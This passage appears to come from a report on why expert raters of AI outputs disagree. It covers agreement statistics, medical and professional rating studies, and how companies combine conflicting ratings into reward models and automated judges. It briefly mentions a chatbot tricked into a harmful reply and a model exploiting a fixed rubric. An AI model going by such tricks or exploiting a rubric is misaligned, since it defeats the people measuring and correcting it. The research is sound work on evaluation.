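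If the handlers had each passed 50 drafts and still matched on 80, chance agreement would have been 0.50 and kappa 0.60. The correction therefore depends heavily on how often raters use each label. Suppose the assistant improves until each handler passes 95 drafts, and they match on 92. Percent agreement is higher than before, but chance agreement rises to 0.905 and kappa falls to 0.16. Kappa falls because very few bad drafts are left on which the handlers could show that they agree, not because they have become worse at their job.

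Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters, and its weighted versions penalize small disagreements less than large ones. Kraus and Kroll recommend Fleiss' kappa for larger groups in which everyone rates every item, and Krippendorff's alpha when different people rate different items. Most companies divide the items among raters, so alpha usually suits them best.

Alpha compares the disagreement within items to the disagreement that would result from shuffling all the ratings among the items:

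alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Alpha can also handle ordered scales and can go below zero. Suppose one rater gives four replies a 4 each and a colleague gives all four a 2. They differ by 2 every time, so their average squared difference is 4. Pairing the eight scores at random would produce some matches and lower that average to about 2.29. Alpha is 1 − 4/2.29, or −0.75. A strongly negative alpha often means that one rater is consistently stricter than another.

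The intraclass correlation (ICC) suits numerical scores. In the version that matters most here, it is the share of all variation in the scores that comes from differences between the replies. The rest comes from strict or lenient raters and from everything else that makes one person's score differ from another's. An ICC of 0.5 means that half the variation reflects the replies. If several raters' scores are averaged, some of the rest cancels out, and the reliability of the average of k raters is

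k × ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC)

If a single rater's ICC is 0.5, the average of three raters' scores has an ICC of 0.75. By a common convention, an ICC below 0.40 is poor, at least 0.60 is good and at least 0.75 is excellent. Like kappa, the ICC drops when the items are all of similar quality, even if the raters behave as before.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) combined these statistics with interviews. They wrote messages from imaginary users with mental health problems, varying how severe the symptoms were and how directly the user described them. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each wrote 90 replies, 360 in total.

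Three certified psychiatrists rated the replies. They first spent 90 minutes together going through the scales, practicing on examples and discussing their differences. Then they worked alone, without knowing which model had written each reply, and scored every reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors.

| Factor | ICC, one rater | ICC, average of three | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and ethical disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | −0.203 |
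| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | −0.014 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | −0.001 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 0.067 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 0.435 | −0.024 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 0.062 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.532 | 0.131 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 0.209 |

By the usual convention, the intraclass correlation (ICC) for a single rater is poor on every factor, and the ICC for the average of three raters doesn't reach "good" on any. Pooled over all factors, the single-rater ICC is 0.269, so about 27% of the variation in scores came from differences between the replies.

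The psychiatrists also disagreed more about dangerous subjects. Jafari and colleagues measured how far the scores for a reply lay from their average. The distance was 0.598 points for replies that risked supporting suicidal thoughts, 0.566 for those that risked supporting self-harm, and 0.461 for replies about ADHD, where clinical guidelines are less prescriptive. They call suicide and self-harm the highest, but in their table the distance was slightly larger, at 0.602, for replies that might reinforce hallucinations. The difference between suicide and ADHD is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is only 0.14 points on a five-point scale.

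Much of the disagreement was in a consistent direction, with Psychiatrist A tending to score higher than B and C. A averaged 4.19 over all factors, B 3.76 and C 3.64. A scored higher than C in 52% of comparisons and lower in 15%. On the boundaries factor, which concerns how clearly a reply states the limits of an AI, C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2. A gave 170 replies a 4, and C gave 163 of those a 2.

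In interviews afterward, the three described different ideas of good care. A checked whether each reply could hurt someone and was fairly generous to those that passed. B worried that a safe but cold reply would make a person close the chat and not seek help. C emphasized that a reply suitable for one cultural community could be wrong for another. Because the model can't determine a user's circumstances, C gave high marks for boundaries only when a reply explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and wasn't presented as therapy.

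Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists hold incompatible clinical philosophies, and that more training or discussion would not resolve the conflict. The scores for boundaries support only part of this. C was applying a clear rule, and anyone can see whether a reply contains a reminder. If the rubric had required the reminder for any score above 2, A could have followed it, and the scores would probably have been much closer, though A would still have thought the requirement unnecessary. Instructions could therefore have resolved the disagreement in the ratings, but only if whoever wrote the rubric chose between A and C.

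The harm scores are harder to interpret because the paper describes their scale in two ways. In the methods section, 5 is the best score on every factor, but in the results section, a high harm score means greater harm. C averaged 4.73 for severity and 4.78 for likelihood, which Jafari and colleagues take to mean that C saw the most danger, but if 5 was the best score, C saw the least. The second reading seems more plausible because A's averages on these factors were also about 4 or higher, so the first would imply that both psychiatrists found most replies very harmful. The second reading would also mean that the low ICCs for harm partly reflect a shortage of dangerous replies, as with the bank's drafts when 95 of 100 pass.

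Pairwise comparisons would have removed some of the disagreement. If C scores every reply two points lower than A does, their scores never match, but they always prefer the same reply in a pair. But pairwise ratings wouldn't show when C considers both replies inadequate.

### Few raters and little context

Three people are too few to show how psychiatrists in general would rate these replies. Jafari and colleagues give a confidence interval of 0.245 to 0.293 for the pooled ICC, but it is narrow mainly because there were many replies. Three other psychiatrists could have produced a very different figure. The team chose raters who differed in specialty, theoretical orientation and patients, which probably increased the disagreement. The panel was less diverse in training, since all three trained in the United States.

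Jafari and colleagues present the result as proof that qualified people can disagree this much after training together, and three raters are enough to show that. A company that hires three psychiatrists can't assume that its own panel will agree more, although it can easily check.

More raters would make the average more stable. Nine psychiatrists would raise the pooled reliability from 0.269 to above 0.75, according to the formula for averaged scores, though 32 would be needed to reach that level for ratings of boundaries. But higher reliability only means that another panel with the same mix of raters would give similar averages. If half the panel shared A's view of disclaimers and half shared C's, the average would reliably be 3, even though neither half would consider that score right.

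The lack of context is a stronger objection. Psychiatrists usually see a patient's behavior and know something of their history, while these raters saw only one message and one reply. B described having to imagine who was receiving the reply and noted that colleagues might imagine someone else. Some of what looks like a conflict of values must therefore come from raters imagining different people. If A pictures a lonely student and C pictures someone in acute crisis, they could score the same reply differently and still agree about how to treat both people.

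Missing context can't explain the boundaries scores, since C applied much the same standard to almost every reply. It is a more likely explanation for the suicide and self-harm scores, because the right response there depends heavily on the person. The study can't show how much of the disagreement came from missing context, because the psychiatrists never rated the same reply with and without a case history. They also rated each reply only once, so it is unknown how consistent each psychiatrist's own ratings would have been.

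A deployed chatbot often has no more information about the user than these raters had. Adding a detailed history to the rating screen could lead raters to agree about a situation the model will never be in, so the bank's raters should see the payment record only if its assistant can also access it.

### Physicians who judge one criterion at a time

Asking experts a more specific question reduces some kinds of disagreement. In OpenAI's HealthBench, physicians judge, yes or no, whether a model's reply to a health question meets a written criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzed 60,896 of these judgments by 186 physicians.

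The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 cases. Nearly all cases had two graders, so two physicians agreed about 77.5% of the time. But because they said yes in 77% of judgments, they would agree about 65% of the time by chance. Kappa is therefore roughly 0.36, close to that of the two handlers who each passed 80 drafts.

Individual strictness mattered very little among the physicians. Differences between them accounted for 2.4% of the variation in labels, and removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the rate of disagreement by 0.06 percentage points. The psychiatrists differed far more in strictness, probably in part because they rated empathy on a five-point scale, which leaves more room for personal standards than a yes-or-no question.

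The clearest cause of disagreement that Borgohain and Mariathas found was missing information. In a separate process, physicians had marked which health questions lacked context or had ambiguous wording, and which involved real medical uncertainty. Graders disagreed on 28.0% of cases with missing context or ambiguous wording, compared with 13.4% of cases where the only uncertainty was medical and 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty. Physicians can apparently agree on whether a reply handles an open medical question properly if the question is clear and gives enough context.

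This supports giving raters more facts before recruiting more raters. But the categories explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so most of it has some other cause. Criteria that required a value judgment also produced more disagreement than factual ones, but this effect was even smaller.

Borgohain and Mariathas attribute 81.8% of the variation in labels to the individual case and interpret it as a mixture of case-specific opinions and momentary inconsistency. This figure overstates disagreement because their calculation has terms for the physician and the criterion but none for the reply. The 81.8% therefore also includes real differences in quality between replies, even when two physicians agree that one reply meets a criterion and another doesn't.

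According to Borgohain and Mariathas, the original HealthBench paper reported agreement between 55% and 75%. In their own data, agreement is about 70% to 81% across seven groups of criteria, so the two ranges can't use the same measure. The lower range looks more like the physicians' F1 scores, which run from 0.57 to 0.73 across themes. For two raters, a label's F1 is twice the number of items they both gave that label, divided by their combined uses of it. HealthBench averages the F1 for "met" and "not met". The two handlers who passed 80 drafts each agreed on 80% of drafts, but their F1 is 0.875 for passes and 0.50 for fails, which averages 0.69.

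Newer adaptations in other languages use the same measure. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version, pairs of physicians who graded replies from models such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5 reached 0.756, compared with 0.728 for the original physicians on English cases that overlap with the original HealthBench. So newer models and a different medical culture made little difference to how well physicians agreed. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which had two groups of physicians grade the same replies to Chinese medical cases, also found uneven agreement. Difficult cases often involved plausible replies that left something implicit, such as when to seek emergency care. Graders can reasonably disagree about whether an implied warning counts as a warning, and a more precise criterion could settle that.

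### Experts who compare finished work

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is closer to preference rating because its graders compare two or more pieces of work. Experienced professionals from 44 occupations judged documents, spreadsheets, presentations and other work produced by models and by people in their field. The graders didn't know who had produced what, and a comparison took over an hour on average.

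The graders' agreement averaged 70.8%. Each verdict counts as 1 if the model's work wins, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the human's work wins. Agreement is 1 minus the difference between two verdicts, so a win and a tie count as half an agreement. Two graders who tossed coins to choose between win and loss would score 50%, and two who chose at random among win, tie and loss would score 56%. Corrected for chance, 70.8% would be at most about 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

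Patwardhan and colleagues say kappa and alpha suit their data less well because the verdicts are ordered. That is a weak reason to omit a correction for chance agreement, since weighted kappa and alpha can both handle ordered verdicts.

The graders had to weigh accuracy against structure, style and appearance, and two accountants who find the same error in a well-designed spreadsheet can reasonably differ about how much it matters. Vague assignments and time pressure probably don't explain most of the disagreement, because the graders considered 89% of the tasks well specified and had plenty of time.

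The graders agreed more about weaker models, whose work was easier to tell from a professional's. A company can likewise expect its experts to agree easily that the untuned model's promise of a refund is wrong, then disagree more as tuning makes the remaining differences smaller. Falling agreement late in a project may therefore be a sign that the model is improving.

*Joules-to-GDP* (2026) describes 83 tasks added to GDPval, which cover 36 more occupations. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a variant of GDPval, which it upgraded in June 2026. According to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, the first generation of that variant used a single model as its judge, so its results can't show how much experts agree.

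### Experts who change their minds

An expert can also disagree with her own earlier ratings. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, studied nine experts, three in language technology research and six in the IT industry, who scored business proposals on qualities such as technical validity, market size and innovativeness. When the experts rescored some of the proposals about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, while 25% fell by a point and 37.5% rose by one.

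A change of one point could be a slip, a changed opinion or uncertainty between a 3 and a 4. Lin and colleagues don't say how many scores were repeated, and these percentages could come from as few as eight repeated scores. The study is a good reason to repeat some items in any rating project, but it gives a poor estimate of how often experts change their minds.

Its main experiment tested how well a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, could learn to reproduce each expert's scores. After fine-tuning on a few of an expert's ratings, the model matched the exact score 22% to 46% of the time, depending on the expert. Lin and colleagues also tried a technique that makes targeted changes to a model's weights. When they also based those changes on the expert's own written criteria, accuracy rose for one expert, stayed the same for one and fell for seven.

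Lin and colleagues infer that experts can't put all their judgment into words. They may be right, but the experts wrote their criteria after scoring the proposals and may have been rationalizing. The model was also weak. After these targeted changes, it matched the experts' innovativeness scores only 4% of the time on average, worse than random guessing on most rating scales. At Bridgewater, by contrast, the experts' written instructions helped make much stronger models more accurate.

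### Underwriters at the same company

Employees can disagree widely even when they share an employer, a training program and a set of guidelines. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe a test at an insurance company in which several underwriters independently set premiums for the same realistic cases. Executives expected two underwriters to differ by around 10%. The median difference was 55% of the average of the two premiums, so if one underwriter quoted $9,500, another might well quote $16,700. The median difference between claims adjusters at the company was 43%.

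These people were both employees and experts, and the company treated them as interchangeable. The executives underestimated how much their staff disagreed by a factor of about five, perhaps because colleagues rarely price the same case and so don't notice their differences. The bank will also miss such disagreement if each complaint goes to a single handler. It could run a similar test cheaply by giving five handlers the same 30 complaints before it collects any training data.

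Kahneman and his coauthors call such a test a noise audit. They distinguish three kinds of noise. Level noise is the difference in average strictness between people, pattern noise is a person's particular reaction to certain cases, and occasion noise makes a person judge the same case differently on another day. Psychiatrist C's low scores for boundaries are level noise, and a handler who is strict only about bereavement cases contributes pattern noise. Preference comparisons remove level noise but not pattern noise or occasion noise.

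The underwriters could set a premium at any amount, which leaves more room for difference than choosing between two replies. The result is strong evidence that people at the same company don't necessarily judge alike, but the 55% figure can't be converted to kappa or percent agreement.

### The same raters with a different question

Agreement also depends on how the question is asked. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested this with 33 postgraduate computer science students and 720 pairs of replies from a public Anthropic dataset. Two students rated each pair in two formats at different times, once by scoring each reply separately from 1 to 5 and once by choosing the better reply or neither. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined.

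Agreement was similar in the two formats, with a kappa of 0.40 for direct preferences and 0.38 for preferences calculated from the separate scores. This counts against a common argument for collecting comparisons, that people find them easier to make consistently.

The same student often gave different answers in the two formats. A student's direct preference matched the one implied by her own scores 60% of the time, about as often as two different students' direct preferences matched each other (59%). The pairs of replies that caused serious disagreement in one format were mostly different from those that caused it in the other. So how hard a pair is to judge depends partly on the rating format, and a company whose experts disagree about an item could try asking about it differently before concluding that they have different values.

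The students were not domain experts, so their agreement is a rough comparison with the expert studies. Their direct preferences also show how much measured agreement depends on the formula used to calculate it.

| How to count agreement between two students | Result |
|---|---|
| Both gave the same verdict | 59% |
| GDPval's formula, with half credit for a tie against a win | 70% |
| Same verdict, or at least one student had no preference | 81% |
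| Weighted kappa | 0.40 |

By GDPval's formula, students with an hour of training agreed with one another almost exactly as often as professionals with many years of experience. This doesn't show that the students were equally reliable, because they compared short chatbot replies, while the professionals compared work that took hours to produce. Nobody knows how well the students would have agreed about the professionals' material.

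Researchers also raise agreement when they discard difficult items. Kappa for the students' direct preferences rises from 0.40 to 0.64 when the pairs they disagreed on most are removed, even though their ratings stay the same. Raters can also agree closely because they share the same faults. Dsouza and Kovatchev had related language models label the same pairs and found kappas above 0.8 for most pairings of models, but the models agreed much less with the students.

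The psychiatrists' 0.269, the physicians' 77.5%, the professionals' 70.8% and the underwriters' 55% can't be ranked because they come from different scales, with different amounts of chance agreement and different proportions of easy items. A bank that wants to know whether its complaint handlers agree with one another more than crowd workers do has to give both groups the same complaints, ask them the same question and apply the same formula to the answers.

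## How a company turns conflicting ratings into one standard

A model in training needs a single target, so a company whose raters disagree has to combine their ratings. The method it uses affects whose judgment influences the model, but engineers often choose one without discussing it, either putting every rating into one file or keeping only the majority's choice.

### Support staff against compliance staff

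Suppose the bank asks support and compliance staff to compare pairs of replies, one warm and one plain. Support staff prefer the warm reply 90% of the time. Compliance staff, who check that the bank follows its regulator's rules, prefer it 20% of the time. If support staff supply 60% of the ratings, the warm reply wins 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 20% = 62% of comparisons. The Bradley–Terry formula gives a reward gap of ln(0.62/0.38), or about +0.49, so training makes the assistant warmer. If support staff supply 40%, the warm reply wins 48%, the gap is about −0.08, and training makes the assistant plainer.

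The change in staffing ratio reverses the bank's target style, even though no rater's preferences have changed. The two styles tie when the team has three support staff for every four compliance staff. In a team of seven with that mix, an eighth member would decide the style.

The way the bank combines the ratings matters just as much. With 60% support staff, the same opinions can produce very different targets.

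| Method | Share won by the warm reply | Reward gap | Whose judgment survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool every rating | 62% | +0.49 | The larger department's, in a weaker form |
| Majority of three random raters per pair | 68% | +0.74 | The larger department's, more strongly |
| Two random raters, with a compliance officer deciding splits | 48% | −0.09 | The compliance officer's, wherever the two raters split |
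| One support specialist | 90% | +2.20 | Hers |
| One compliance specialist | 20% | −1.39 | Hers |
| A separate model for each department | 90% and 20% | +2.20 and −1.39 | Both departments', until someone chooses a model |

### Votes, averages and adjudicators

Majority voting removes careless mistakes well, but it also removes a minority's settled opinion. Larger panels make this worse. With nine raters per pair, the warm reply wins the majority vote on 77% of pairs, and with a very large panel it wins on nearly all of them, even though 38% of individual ratings favor the plain reply.

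Averaging scores gives more weight to raters with strong preferences. Suppose six support staff give the warm reply a 4 and the plain one a 3, while four compliance staff give the warm reply a 1 and the plain one a 4. The warm reply wins a vote by six to four but has the lower average score, 2.8 to 3.4. That is a good result if the compliance staff have spotted a breach of the rules, but a bad one if they just use the ends of the scale more freely, because averaging gives the most influence to raters who do that.

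Many teams have two people rate each item and send disagreements to an adjudicator, who decides the label. In the bank's case, two random raters disagree on 47% of pairs, so the adjudicator sets almost half the labels. If she comes from compliance and shares her department's preferences, she lowers the warm reply's share from 62% to 48%, the same effect as reducing support staff from 60% to 40% of the team. She also never sees items where both raters made the same mistake.

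Companies often have the most senior person resolve conflicting ratings. Seniority is a reasonable guide where experience improves judgment, but relying on it can also settle a disagreement that nobody has examined. In the ophthalmology study, where most residents' choices favored the AI and most consultants' choices didn't, a seniority rule would have made the consultants' view the standard.

### What happens when there are three replies

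Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rating but isn't given to the reward model. A rater's department is an example. They imagine a college-admissions assistant, most of whose users are well-off and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. Training on the users' ratings makes the assistant leave out the grant, which slightly helps the majority and badly hurts the students who need it.

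With enough data, a standard reward model provably ranks replies by Borda count, a voting rule from the 18th century. A reply's Borda count is the share of raters who prefer it to each alternative, averaged over all the alternatives. With two replies, this gives the same winner as a majority vote, but adding a third reply can change the result.

Suppose the bank's assistant writes a warm reply, a plain reply and a clumsier version of the plain one. Six support staff rank them in that order. Four compliance staff put the plain reply first, the clumsy one second and the warm one last. Sixty percent of raters prefer the warm reply to each of the others, so its Borda count, the average of those shares, is 0.6. The plain reply is preferred by 40% over the warm one and by 100% over the clumsy one, which averages 0.7. The plain reply therefore earns the highest reward, even though six of the ten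 raters prefer the warm one, which would have won if the clumsy reply had been left out.

The result changes again if an engineer first replaces the ratings on each pair with the majority's choice. The warm reply then wins both its contests and ranks first. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), identifies this as Copeland's rule, which counts how many head-to-head majorities a reply wins. A step that looks like data cleaning can therefore determine which department's preferred reply ranks first.

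Near-copies are common because a language model tends to write the same answer in slightly different words. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction by Procaccia and colleagues that gives less weight to replies that are similar to many others. The correction depends on a measure of similarity, which somebody has to choose.

The Borda result assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each reply any score. Real reward models are more limited because they have to generalize. Ge and colleagues showed that, in a simplified linear model, training can rank one reply below another even when every rater preferred the first. However, *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result by Xiao and colleagues that standard training does follow the majority when a single evaluator labels each comparison.

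Comparisons also leave out how much a choice matters to each person. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz and colleagues, 2025) studies how much benefit can be lost as a result. Distortion is the average benefit of the best possible policy divided by that of the chosen policy, in the worst case that fits the comparisons. The parameter η measures how sharply raters respond to differences in quality. When η is large, the worst-case distortion of standard training is at least about η. With one comparison from each rater, no method can guarantee distortion below about η/2. Standard training can thus be at least twice as bad as the best available guarantee, though a typical company may be nowhere near the worst case. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) cites a reply by Oko and colleagues subtitled "RLHF is a decent utilitarian aligner", so theorists still disagree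 about how serious the problem is.

### Discussion until the experts agree

Databricks runs workshops for customers of its Judge Builder, a tool for creating automated judges. In one case, three experts rated the same output 1, 5 and neutral. Averaging would have given a neutral rating, and a majority vote would have produced no verdict. Discussion can show whether such experts have read the criterion differently or want different things. Databricks has teams rate small batches and check their agreement before continuing. This is sensible, since a misreading is much easier to fix after 20 items than after 500.

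Databricks also claims that this method produces reliability scores of up to 0.6, compared with a typical 0.3 from outside annotation services. That comparison is weak evidence for using in-house experts, because it comes from a company selling the method and sets a best result against a typical one. Unless both groups rated the same material, the mix of items could explain part of the difference. The workshop raters had also discussed the criteria, and an outside team might do as well after the same discussion. A score of 0.3 also doesn't show that outside raters are careless, since the three psychiatrists reached only 0.27 after training together. Chrome for Developers' *Build an expert judge* recommends aiming for a kappa of at least 0.61, which even Databricks' best figure would just miss if it is a kappa.

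Raters can also agree more without their labels becoming more accurate. Suppose two experts mark replies as pass or fail, half the replies deserve to pass, and each expert is right 80% of the time, independently of the other. They agree on 68% of items, and their kappa is 0.36. After a discussion, the second expert starts adopting the first one's verdict on three of every eight items. Kappa rises to 0.60, but each expert is still right 80% of the time. The second opinion is also less useful to the company, because the two experts now make the same mistakes more often.

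A company can check for this by having the experts record their verdicts before they talk, then rate new items alone afterward. It could also compare their verdicts with what happened later, such as whether the customer complained again. Chrome for Developers suggests using 30 to 50 samples and revising the rubric until kappa reaches 0.61. With two raters and 50 evenly balanced items, a measured kappa of 0.6 could reflect a true value anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.8, so a team that repeats the test often enough may pass by luck.

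Experts may also help write a standard and then lose control of how others apply it. In *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026) followed a university team for 12 weeks as it built a chatbot that advises teachers. Teaching experts refined the criteria for an automated judge in three 90-minute workshops, with two experts in each. The team then asked experts to rate whole conversations, but they found this too tedious, so the developers took over, believing they had learned how the experts would apply the criteria. When most scores on a criterion were perfect, the technical lead took that as a sign that it might not matter and tried another.

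### One principal expert

The consultant Hamel Husain prefers to have one person set the standard from the start. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation*, a guide on his site hamel.dev, he argues that most organizations have one or two people whose judgment is crucial to the product. For a support chatbot, that person might be the customer service director. The expert marks each output as pass or fail and writes a critique that a new employee could understand. Engineers add these critiques to an automated judge's instructions and revise the instructions until the judge's verdicts match the expert's.

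Husain says this keeps the standard consistent, brings out expectations the expert couldn't have listed in advance, and makes her more likely to approve of the product. He usually starts with about 30 examples and continues until he stops finding new kinds of failure.

His main case is Honeycomb, a software company whose assistant turns plain-English questions into database queries. After three rounds of revision, the automated judge agreed with the company's expert, Phillip Carter, more than 90% of the time. About half the queries were bad, so chance agreement was around 50% and kappa was above roughly 0.8. One person is clearly easier for a judge to match than a divided committee, but queries also have more definite right answers than complaint letters do. For example, Carter rejected a query meant to find the slowest trace because it would not identify the trace.

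If the bank chooses a support specialist instead of a compliance specialist, the reward gap moves from −1.39 to +2.20, a far bigger change than the shift in staffing produced. However, everyone at the bank can see who made the decision and argue with her, which they can't do with a staffing ratio they don't know about. This is probably the best reason to use Husain's method, though it doesn't settle whether the specialist is entitled to decide for customers.

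Chrome for Developers warns that a judge built on one expert inherits her biases. Her standard may also shift. Carter said the judge's explanations made him notice that he was inconsistent on some edge cases. To catch such inconsistency, Chrome's guide suggests that a lone expert blindly re-rate a random 10% of her items a week later. It also suggests that a second expert audit a small subset, which would show the bank how much of its standard reflects only the first expert's judgment.

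Coverage is harder to fix. The bank could name a different expert for each subject, but it would still need a rule for complaints that involve more than one subject.

Husain calls it "a recipe for disaster" when developers act as the expert themselves or pick a convenient substitute, such as their boss. He accepts a founder or chief executive as the expert in a small company, provided the team regularly checks that person's assumptions against user feedback. He also says that nobody can please everyone and that satisfying the principal expert is what matters. This advice is practical for finishing a project, but it doesn't adequately address the objection of a compliance officer who thinks a reply is unlawful.

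A company can also end up with a single decision-maker by accident, for instance by copying the Databricks sample code that reads only the first human grade.

### Separate scores for warmth and compliance

The two departments may agree more than their overall choices suggest. Both might give the warm reply 5 for warmth and 2 for compliance, and the plain reply 2 for warmth and 5 for compliance. They would then disagree about how much each quality matters.

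If warmth counts for 60% of the total, the warm reply wins by 3.8 to 3.2. If it counts for 40%, the plain reply wins by the same margin. The weights now determine which reply wins, as the staffing ratio did before, but someone has to write them down. The bank could also set a minimum, so that a reply scoring below 3 for compliance is rejected however warm it is. Each department still judges its own field, and whoever sets the weights and minimums decides the trade-off between fields.

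Husain objects to dashboards full of five-point scales because nobody knows what separates a 3 from a 4. In his experience, the scores also tend not to correlate with an expert's overall verdict. A few yes-or-no checks with written reasons would avoid much of this problem, and the bank could still ask the expert for an overall pass-or-fail verdict to see whether the checks miss something.

### Criteria that change during the work

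Raters often discover what they want by rating. Shankar and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, named this "criteria drift" after watching nine people grade a model's attempts to pick out names in tweets. Five participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of mistakes, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them, for instance, first failed any output with an entity that wasn't a proper noun, then decided it was enough for most entities to be proper nouns.

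One participant twice gave an output a bad grade to match earlier grades, without believing the output was bad. Doing this would help a rater pass a consistency check, but the resulting label doesn't record what the rater thinks.

The study was small, and its participants were programmers trying out a research tool. But in *Who's Keeping Score?*, Chopra, Shankar and colleagues (2026) saw much the same thing among 12 people who had used automated judges in company systems. These users also found their criteria gradually while looking at scores, and one wondered whether the list would ever be complete. The researchers then built a tool that compares records in pairs, proposes criteria from the results and lets the user edit them.

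A rater's standard can drift during the work, leaving ratings made under two standards in one file. Suppose a complaints handler at a bank fails every reply without an exact date, then decides after 150 complaints that "within five working days" is good enough. Her early and late ratings now conflict, and an engineer could mistake this for carelessness. If the bank records the date and guideline version with each rating, it can ask her to redo the first 150. A short practice round also helps, and one participant in Shankar's study thought everyone should look at 20 examples before choosing criteria.

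Editing an automated judge's instructions may not be enough to change its verdicts. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), researchers reversed the meaning of criteria for 1,000 health conversations, which should have reversed every verdict. The verdict reversed in only 16.8% of cases with Google's Gemma and 32.2% with Meta's LLaMA. A small model wrote the reversed criteria, so some may have been faulty, although the researchers checked a sample by hand. Edits can also change more than intended. One practitioner in the study by Chopra and colleagues wanted a local correction, but the model re-scored everything. After any change to the criteria, a company should therefore retest the judge on items experts have already rated.

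Some training methods change the criteria automatically. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) describes adding criteria during training as new errors appear, including some that penalize replies padded with detail. This can stop a model from exploiting a fixed rubric, but the new criteria are not the experts' own unless the experts review them.

### What individual labels make possible

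All these methods discard information, so a company should keep the original ratings, along with who gave them and why. It can then try another method later without paying for new ratings. For example, if the bank decides that its two departments should count equally, it can reweight the ratings and get 55% for the warm reply, regardless of how many raters each department supplied.

Rater identities also let the bank tell whether 62% reflects a mild common preference or two opposing camps. Suppose each person rates two similar pairs. If everyone preferred warmth 62% of the time, a person would make the same kind of choice twice in 53% of cases. With the bank's two departments, the figure is 76%. The bank can't detect this difference in an anonymous file because it can't tell which ratings came from the same person. Halpern and colleagues report more generally that, under certain assumptions,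 two comparisons per person can be enough to identify the different types of rater.

Raters can also mark more than one answer as acceptable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) tested eight commercial models as judges on 11 rating tasks. Judges selected by making people pick one answer sometimes performed up to 30% worse than those selected by letting people mark every reasonable answer. In a test on toxic comments, the judge that ranked first when raters could mark several answers ranked seventh of eight when they had to pick one. Recording both answers lets the company decide later how to treat borderline cases. A strict moderator, for example, may want to remove them all.

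If nobody recorded the raters' identities, a model can still estimate how much opinions vary. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that predict a range of scores for each reply. They used an Anthropic dataset in which raters had judged half the pairs on helpfulness and half on harmlessness, much like the bank's two departments. They then tested whether each model scored a safe reply higher than a harmful one that a trick prompt had drawn out of a chatbot.

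| Reward model | Preferred the harmful reply | Matched raters' choices on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness ratings only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, with one score per reply | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, judged by the low end of a range | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Pooling the ratings produced a compromise that nobody had specified. Scoring each reply by the low end of its range of plausible ratings roughly halved the preference for harmful replies, with little loss of helpfulness. This method gives the most weight to the harshest plausible opinion of each reply, so it is better suited to judging safety than tone.

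A company can also learn how far to trust each rater. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) does this by multiplying the reward gap in the Bradley–Terry formula by a number for each expert. The number is positive for a reliable expert, near zero for one who rates at random, and negative for one who is consistently wrong. A negative number makes training reverse that expert's ratings. The method worked in tests with simulated experts and robot-control tasks, as long as most experts were reliable.

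The method could go badly wrong at the bank. If the raters compared only warm and plain replies, and support staff had a trust value of 1, the best-fitting value for compliance staff would be −0.63. Training would then count compliance staff's votes for the plain reply as evidence for the warm one. The method assumes that one correct standard exists and that the majority is closer to it, which is what the two departments dispute.

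Separate models avoid that assumption but need more ratings. The bank could use the compliance model for complaints that might reach the ombudsman and the support model for routine apologies. But if it has only 200 ratings and support staff gave 60% of them, the compliance model has just 80 to learn from. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) instead proposes reflecting each group in proportion to its size. If the assistant did this by varying its replies at random, two customers with the same complaint could get different answers.

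## What raters gain or lose by rating honestly

Every method of combining ratings relies on raters to report what they think. Raters have an incentive conflict when their honest rating differs from the one that serves their interests. A complaint handler at the bank might pick reply B even though she thinks reply A is better, or would think so if she read both properly. She might do this to save effort, to conform or for strategic reasons.

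| Form | Why she picks B | If the bank repeats the item later | If the bank inserts an item with an obvious answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low effort | She wants to go home and hasn't read the replies | She often changes her answer | She gets about half of such items wrong |
| Conformity | Her manager likes replies of that kind | She gives the same answer | She gets it right |
| Strategic rating | A model trained to prefer B would suit her department | She gives the same answer | She usually gets it right |

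Low effort mostly adds noise, while conformity and strategic rating push the model in a particular direction. Most research on raters' incentives concerns low effort, which is the easiest of the three to detect.

### The price of a careful rating

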